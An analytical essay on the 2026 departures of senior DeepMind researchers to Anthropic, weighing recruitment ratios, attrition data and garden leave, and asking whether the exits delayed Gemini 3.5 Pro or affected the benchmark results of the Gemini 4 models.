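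But Jumper, Adler and Pritzel also chose the same company. If each had a one-in-four chance of going to Anthropic and they chose independently, all three would go there one time in 64. Their decisions were therefore probably connected.

### The 11-to-1 figure is from 2025

When Bloomberg reported on Adler and Pritzel, The Decoder added that engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic eleven times more often than the reverse. It credited SignalFire but gave no date for the figure, so readers could easily have thought it measured the departures then in the news.

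The figure was more than a year old. SignalFire (2025) published it as "nearly 11:1" on 20 May 2025, and *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported it two weeks later. SignalFire's analysis of the AI laboratories covered 2023 and 2024 and relied on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. The firm's next annual report came out on 22 June 2026, two days before Bloomberg's story, and did not update the ratio.

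So the figure can't show that departures to Anthropic sped up in 2026. But if the flow was already this uneven in 2023 and 2024, the imbalance began before the Gemini delays, the Pentagon agreement and Anthropic's preparations to go public, though those events may have added to it.

SignalFire did not publish the number of moves. There could have been 110 in one direction and 10 in the other, or only 11 and 1, in which case one more move to DeepMind would have halved the ratio.

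Some imbalance is also inevitable between a large laboratory and a small, growing one. Suppose the large one has 4,000 staff and the small one 500, and 5% of each leave in a year. That puts 200 people from the large laboratory and 25 from the small one on the job market. Across the industry there are 5,000 suitable openings, 500 of them at the small laboratory and 400 at the large one. If leavers have no preference and simply spread themselves across the openings, the moves are

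$$200 \times \frac{500}{5000} = 20 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 25 \times \frac{400}{5000} = 2$$

In the example, ten people move to the small laboratory for every one who moves the other way, although nobody thinks the small laboratory is a better place to work. Most of the imbalance arises because the large laboratory has eight times as many people who could leave.

This objection assumes that the 11 to 1 figure for DeepMind is a count of moves. SignalFire wrote that engineers were "8 times more likely" to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, which sounds like a comparison of each person's chances. If the DeepMind figure is also a ratio of chances, it already accounts for the difference in size and is strong evidence of a preference for Anthropic. But SignalFire also said some of the imbalance was to be expected because DeepMind's team was larger and longer established. A larger team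 would create an imbalance only in a count of moves, so the figure is more likely a count.

The same report also had good retention figures for DeepMind, which later coverage mostly left out. SignalFire found that 78% of DeepMind's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These people were hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. DeepMind was keeping its new staff almost as well as Anthropic, even though far more people were moving from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way.

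### What Google said about its own staff

Google has better data than any outsider. In late July it told Axios that attrition among its AI staff was lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. It also said more than 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted.

Google's statement about attrition, if accurate, is the most direct evidence against an exodus, at least one that had begun by June. It doesn't contradict Zeki's figures, because Google compared 2026 with 2025, while Zeki compared 2026 with 2023. Attrition could have risen for two years and then dipped. Google also counted AI staff across the company, a group it did not define, while Zeki looked only at DeepMind. Departures from Gemini could be hidden in an average that includes thousands of people working on AI for advertising or maps.

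An attrition rate can also fall while the number of departures rises. If a laboratory grows from 2,000 to 2,500 people and its yearly exits rise from 100 to 115, attrition falls from 5% to 4.6%. Google gave neither its attrition rate nor its number of departures.

The acceptance figure shows that Google could still attract the people it chose, though it is less impressive beside Anthropic's rate, which SignalFire puts at 95%. It excludes anyone who never applied or who dropped out before receiving an offer. It also combines new graduates with the few senior researchers whom every laboratory wants, so it could stay above 90% even if no recruit matched Shazeer.

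### Had Google counted the people who left in June?

Google did not say whether its attrition rate included people who had announced their departure but were still on the payroll. Companies usually count employees as gone on their last day of employment, so anyone on garden leave still counts as an employee. Jumper reportedly had a year of garden leave, so by that method he would not count as a leaver until 2027.

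Adler and Pritzel were probably missing from the figure as well. Their plans became public six days before the half-year ended, and in July The Decoder still described their arrival at Anthropic as upcoming. Two or three people would hardly change a company-wide rate, but the same delay applies to everyone in London with a long notice period. If many of them wait six to 12 months, attrition in the first half of 2026 partly reflects decisions made in 2025, before most of the events that supposedly caused the exodus.

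Outside analysts have a similar problem, because someone on garden leave may not update their LinkedIn page until the new job starts. CTech, an Israeli business site, noted that people don't usually record layoffs or retirements there in real time either. Zeki's figures for August probably missed some people who had already decided to leave. If the June departures started a wider movement out of DeepMind, much of it would show up only in data from late 2026 and the first half of 2027.

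## Did the departures set Gemini back?

Gemini fell behind its rivals before Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel left, and it caught up within about four months of the news of their departure. Google appears never to have released Gemini 3.5 Pro, the model it was struggling with in June, but in October a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place in an independent ranking. If losing them did any harm, it was too small to show in that record. But they may have done some of the work on Gemini 4 before they left, and nobody knows how good it would have been if they had stayed.

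### The releases and the departures

| Date | Gemini | Departures made public |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro leads its rivals | |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | David Silver |
| May | Google promises Gemini 3.5 Pro for June | |
| June | 3.5 Pro misses its date | Noam Shazeer, John Jumper, Adler, Pritzel, Alex Turner |
| Mid-July | 3.5 Pro misses a second date | |
| 21 July | Three smaller Flash models | |
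| 5 August | | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon, for selected users | |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users | |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon, for the public | |

Kan and colleagues thought Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the world's best model in November 2025. By August 2026 they ranked Gemini eighth or ninth. The fall looks worse than it was, because the ranking covers only released models. Google's strongest released model was then Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of its smaller, cheaper models, while other companies had released their flagships. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Flash was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

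Google had announced 3.6 Flash and two other small models on 21 July, in Doshi's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026). 3.6 Flash was cheaper to use because it produced fewer tokens. *Google annonce les modèles Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite*, on the French site Developpez.com, reports a 17% reduction from the previous version, and 65% on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test. So Google was still improving its models a month after the June departures, but it had not released a new flagship.

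### What became of Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google seemed close to releasing 3.5 Pro in July. The model appeared on Arena, a site where people compare AI models, and disappeared after 30 minutes. One user had time for a single drawing test, according to 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026).

Rumours on social media gave 17 July as the launch date and claimed that 3.5 Pro beat the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg then reported that the release had been delayed again, partly because of problems with coding, according to Southern's (2026) *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*. Google had updated the model's training data in late June to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing, according to 华尔街见闻's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*, a Chinese account of the same report. Kan and colleagues had heard a rumour that 3.5 Pro was only about as good as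 Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. Google's decision to delay the release fits this rumour better than the claim that 3.5 Pro beat its rivals.

On 7 August Kan and colleagues wrote that Google had "silently canceled" the model, but they did not explain how they knew. Three days later, Nolan quoted a Google spokesperson as saying the model was in testing. 凤凰网 reported on 11 August that Google might have shelved it, but that report relied on Kan and colleagues, so it isn't a second source.

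Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, provided better evidence. It described Argon as Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months, following Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Google had therefore gone from 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 without releasing 3.5 Pro. It may have formally cancelled 3.5 Pro, or kept working on it until Gemini 4 made it pointless.

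### Why the delay is weak evidence

The model must have been in trouble well before 17 June, when Shazeer announced he was leaving, because Bloomberg's sources said in mid-July that it was already months behind. The delay otherwise seems to fit the departures well. Google missed its target in the same month that Shazeer, Jumper, Adler and Pritzel made their plans, and the model was weakest at coding, which Adler and Jumper had been working on.

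Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delay on the neglect of coding, which one of them told Nolan went back to the summer of 2025. An employee who had worked on training models gave Axios a similar account. The two outlets may have spoken to the same person, and engineers have an obvious reason to blame their managers' priorities. But the explanation fits with Google having a coding strike team, which it probably wouldn't have needed by April if coding had been going well while Adler and Jumper were there.

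None of the ten prominent people who left in 2026 had gone by the summer of 2025, but other researchers had, and Meta was recruiting from DeepMind that summer. By August 2026, Kan and colleagues had been telling clients for months that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, partly because so many people had left its reinforcement-learning teams, but they gave no figures. If they were right, departures contributed to the delay, but the ones that mattered most probably came before Adler's and Pritzel's.

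The delay may also have contributed to the departures. Employees told Nolan that frustration at being behind was one reason people left, along with rivals' offers and the hope of getting rich from shares. If so, the delay and the resignations would coincide even if no resignation had slowed the model.

Google's failed attempt to improve 3.5 Pro's coding in late June is the best evidence that the departures set Gemini back. It came at about the time that Adler's and Jumper's plans to leave became public. If they were already on garden leave, the coding group had lost two senior people just when it needed them. Still, they had been in the group for months without solving the problem, and it is difficult to fix a year-old weakness with a late change of data.

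### How far Gemini recovered

Artificial Analysis combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Argon scored 53 in September, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Some of the biggest gains were in agentic work, where Gemini had been weak. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Google's score rose from about 4% to 57%, behind three models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

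Four weeks later, Carbon put Google back in first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It scored 59 on a new version of the index, nine points above Argon, and came first in four of the nine tests. Among coding agents it was second, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis thought this result stood out because Google "has historically underperformed in this area". Carbon was available only to selected users.

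Neon was open to the public from the start. On 18 November it scored 61 and ranked third, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were ahead of it. In coding Neon was level with Anthropic's best models and much cheaper:

| Model | Coding agent score | Average cost per task |
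|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

A one-point lead is too small to mean much. The difference in cost is large: Neon's tasks cost 54% as much as Opus 5.5's and 44% as much as Fable 5.2's. But these are the prices customers pay, and Google can afford to charge less because it designs its own chips and has other profitable businesses. The scores also depend partly on the software around each model. Neon ran in Google's coding tool, Antigravity, and the Claude models ran in Claude Code.

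October's coding scores can't be reliably compared with November's. Between the two articles, Carbon's score fell from 59 to 55 and Opus 5.5's from 62 to 58. Two rival models are unlikely to have become worse by the same amount in three weeks, so Artificial Analysis probably changed the test or how it calculates the score.

Other evidence from November suggests that Neon was a strong model. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Neon had replaced Argon in the Gemini app. *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* (Copes, 2026) reported that it was second on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, on 23 November.

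On 7 August Kan and colleagues put Google's chances of ever having the best model again at zero, but Carbon took first place less than 12 weeks later. They also thought that Meta and SpaceX's AI business would probably overtake Gemini by the end of the year, but in November neither had a model above Neon on the index. Departures were part of their case, although they considered Google's slow and cautious culture the deeper problem. They discussed whether a new team could start afresh and catch up, but dismissed the possibility.

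Axios had been more careful in July, when it observed that AI companies regularly overtake one another and that leads tend to be short. Google's lead after its recovery was also short. Google fell from first to third in three weeks, and the June departures don't plausibly explain that drop.

### How Google explained the recovery

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), in Decrypt, reports that in October Google DeepMind attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and greater organisational investment. If that is right, the recovery is poor evidence of how much the departures mattered, because a company can lose good researchers and still produce a better model by spending more on chips. Axios reported in July that Google was on track to spend $190 billion that year. By late November Alphabet planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure, according to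 The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

"Organisational investment" could mean any of several things, including the permanent coding team, extra staff, retention bonuses or the change of leadership in August. The new leaders deserve little credit for starting Gemini 4, because Google had said in July that it was already training the model. Google also didn't link the leadership change to the late models in what it told Axios.

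Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over DeepMind in August, said in November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was also a major factor in the laboratory's progress. Figures from Google's safety report on Argon, as relayed by The News International, offer some support: AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes that relied heavily on AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September.

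Those figures measure how much Google's engineers used AI, not how much faster they worked. Sergey Brin had ordered the Gemini engineers to use it for complicated tasks, so some increase in use was certain. About 88% of the changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. Decrypt also reported in October that DeepMind had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing what happened afterwards, or he may have been more enthusiastic in an interview than his colleagues were in a technical report.

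His explanation concerns the kind of work Adler did. If good coding agents can do more of a laboratory's engineering, losing any one engineer does less harm. But engineers still have to build those agents, and Google's engineers may have spent the autumn using tools that Adler had helped to improve.

### How much of the work was done before June?

By this reading, Adler and Pritzel had probably already done much of their work on Gemini 4 when they left, so the model was partly theirs and Google's recovery doesn't show that it could manage without them. The harm from losing them would appear only in later models.

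The argument that the departures did not set Gemini back is stronger for Pritzel. Google announced on 21 July that it was pretraining Gemini 4, less than four weeks after Bloomberg reported that he was leaving. Developers make the main decisions about a pretraining run before it starts, and for a run that large they probably took months. If Pritzel was involved in those decisions, Google kept the benefit of his judgement when he left.

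Adler's case is different because most coding training comes after pretraining. Argon reached its first users only 71 days after Google's July announcement, and Carbon followed four weeks later, so much of the post-training must have taken place between August and October, when Adler had left or was leaving. His former colleagues could still use the tasks, tests and software he left behind, but they must have kept making new tasks as the model improved. Gemini's good coding scores in the autumn are fair evidence that Google could do this part of the work without him.

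Carbon and Argon also have the same standard price per token, which would make sense if they are the same size and Carbon is a version with more or better training. If so, Google gained nine points in four weeks largely through the kind of work that Adler had specialised in. The price is only a hint, since companies can charge the same for quite different models.

A loss could still be hidden in these results. Gemini might have reached the same level sooner if both men had stayed, or it might have gone higher. At the pace between Argon and Carbon, a delay of two weeks would have cost about four and a half points:

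$$\frac{9 \text{ points}}{28 \text{ days}} \times 14 \text{ days} = 4.5 \text{ points}$$

That pace was exceptional, so a delay would usually do less harm. Even so, an outsider could not detect a two-week delay from the release dates, and a few points can decide which company comes first. The departures may have hurt Google even though Gemini recovered.

### Did Anthropic gain anything?

No known public account credits Adler or Pritzel with any part of a Claude model. Claude was ahead of Gemini in coding long before they decided to move, so its high scores in the autumn are not evidence of what they contributed.

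They may not have started work by then. With six months of garden leave, they would have had nothing to do with Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5. If they started over the summer, they could have helped with the last stages of training or with testing, but they would have arrived late for decisions about pretraining.

Garden leave also makes it harder to compare the two companies, because Google loses a researcher's work when the leave begins but the rival gains nothing until it ends. A comparison of Gemini and Claude in November might therefore include most of the harm to Google's coding and none of the benefit to Anthropic. By the middle of 2027 the opposite could be true, if Google has replaced Adler and Pritzel and they have settled in at Anthropic.

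### What a fair comparison would need

It isn't enough to compare Gemini before and after June, because Google changed its spending, its leaders and its priorities at the same time. A better method is to compare a team that lost people with similar teams that didn't. Suppose a coding team had been gaining two points a month on an internal test and gained three a month after a senior researcher left. It would seem to have managed well. But if similar teams went from two points to four in the same period, the departure may have cost the team a point a month:

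$$(3 - 2) - (4 - 2) = -1$$

The teams would need to have had similar increases in computing power, or Google could mistake the effect of a chip shortage for the effect of losing a researcher. Google would also need to study many departures, since one team can have a bad few months for many reasons. And because people tend to leave projects that are already going badly, departures look more harmful than they are, and Google would have to allow for this.

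Google can measure the effect on pretraining more directly, using the forecasts its researchers make from small runs. If those forecasts became less accurate for large models planned after June, that would suggest the team had lost some of its judgement. Google could check this in its own records, along with when Adler and Pritzel stopped work and what each had decided by then.

Outsiders have none of this information. The first large Gemini model that Google planned entirely after Pritzel left will give them a rough test of the effect of his absence, but they will still have to guess how much of the result was due to him.
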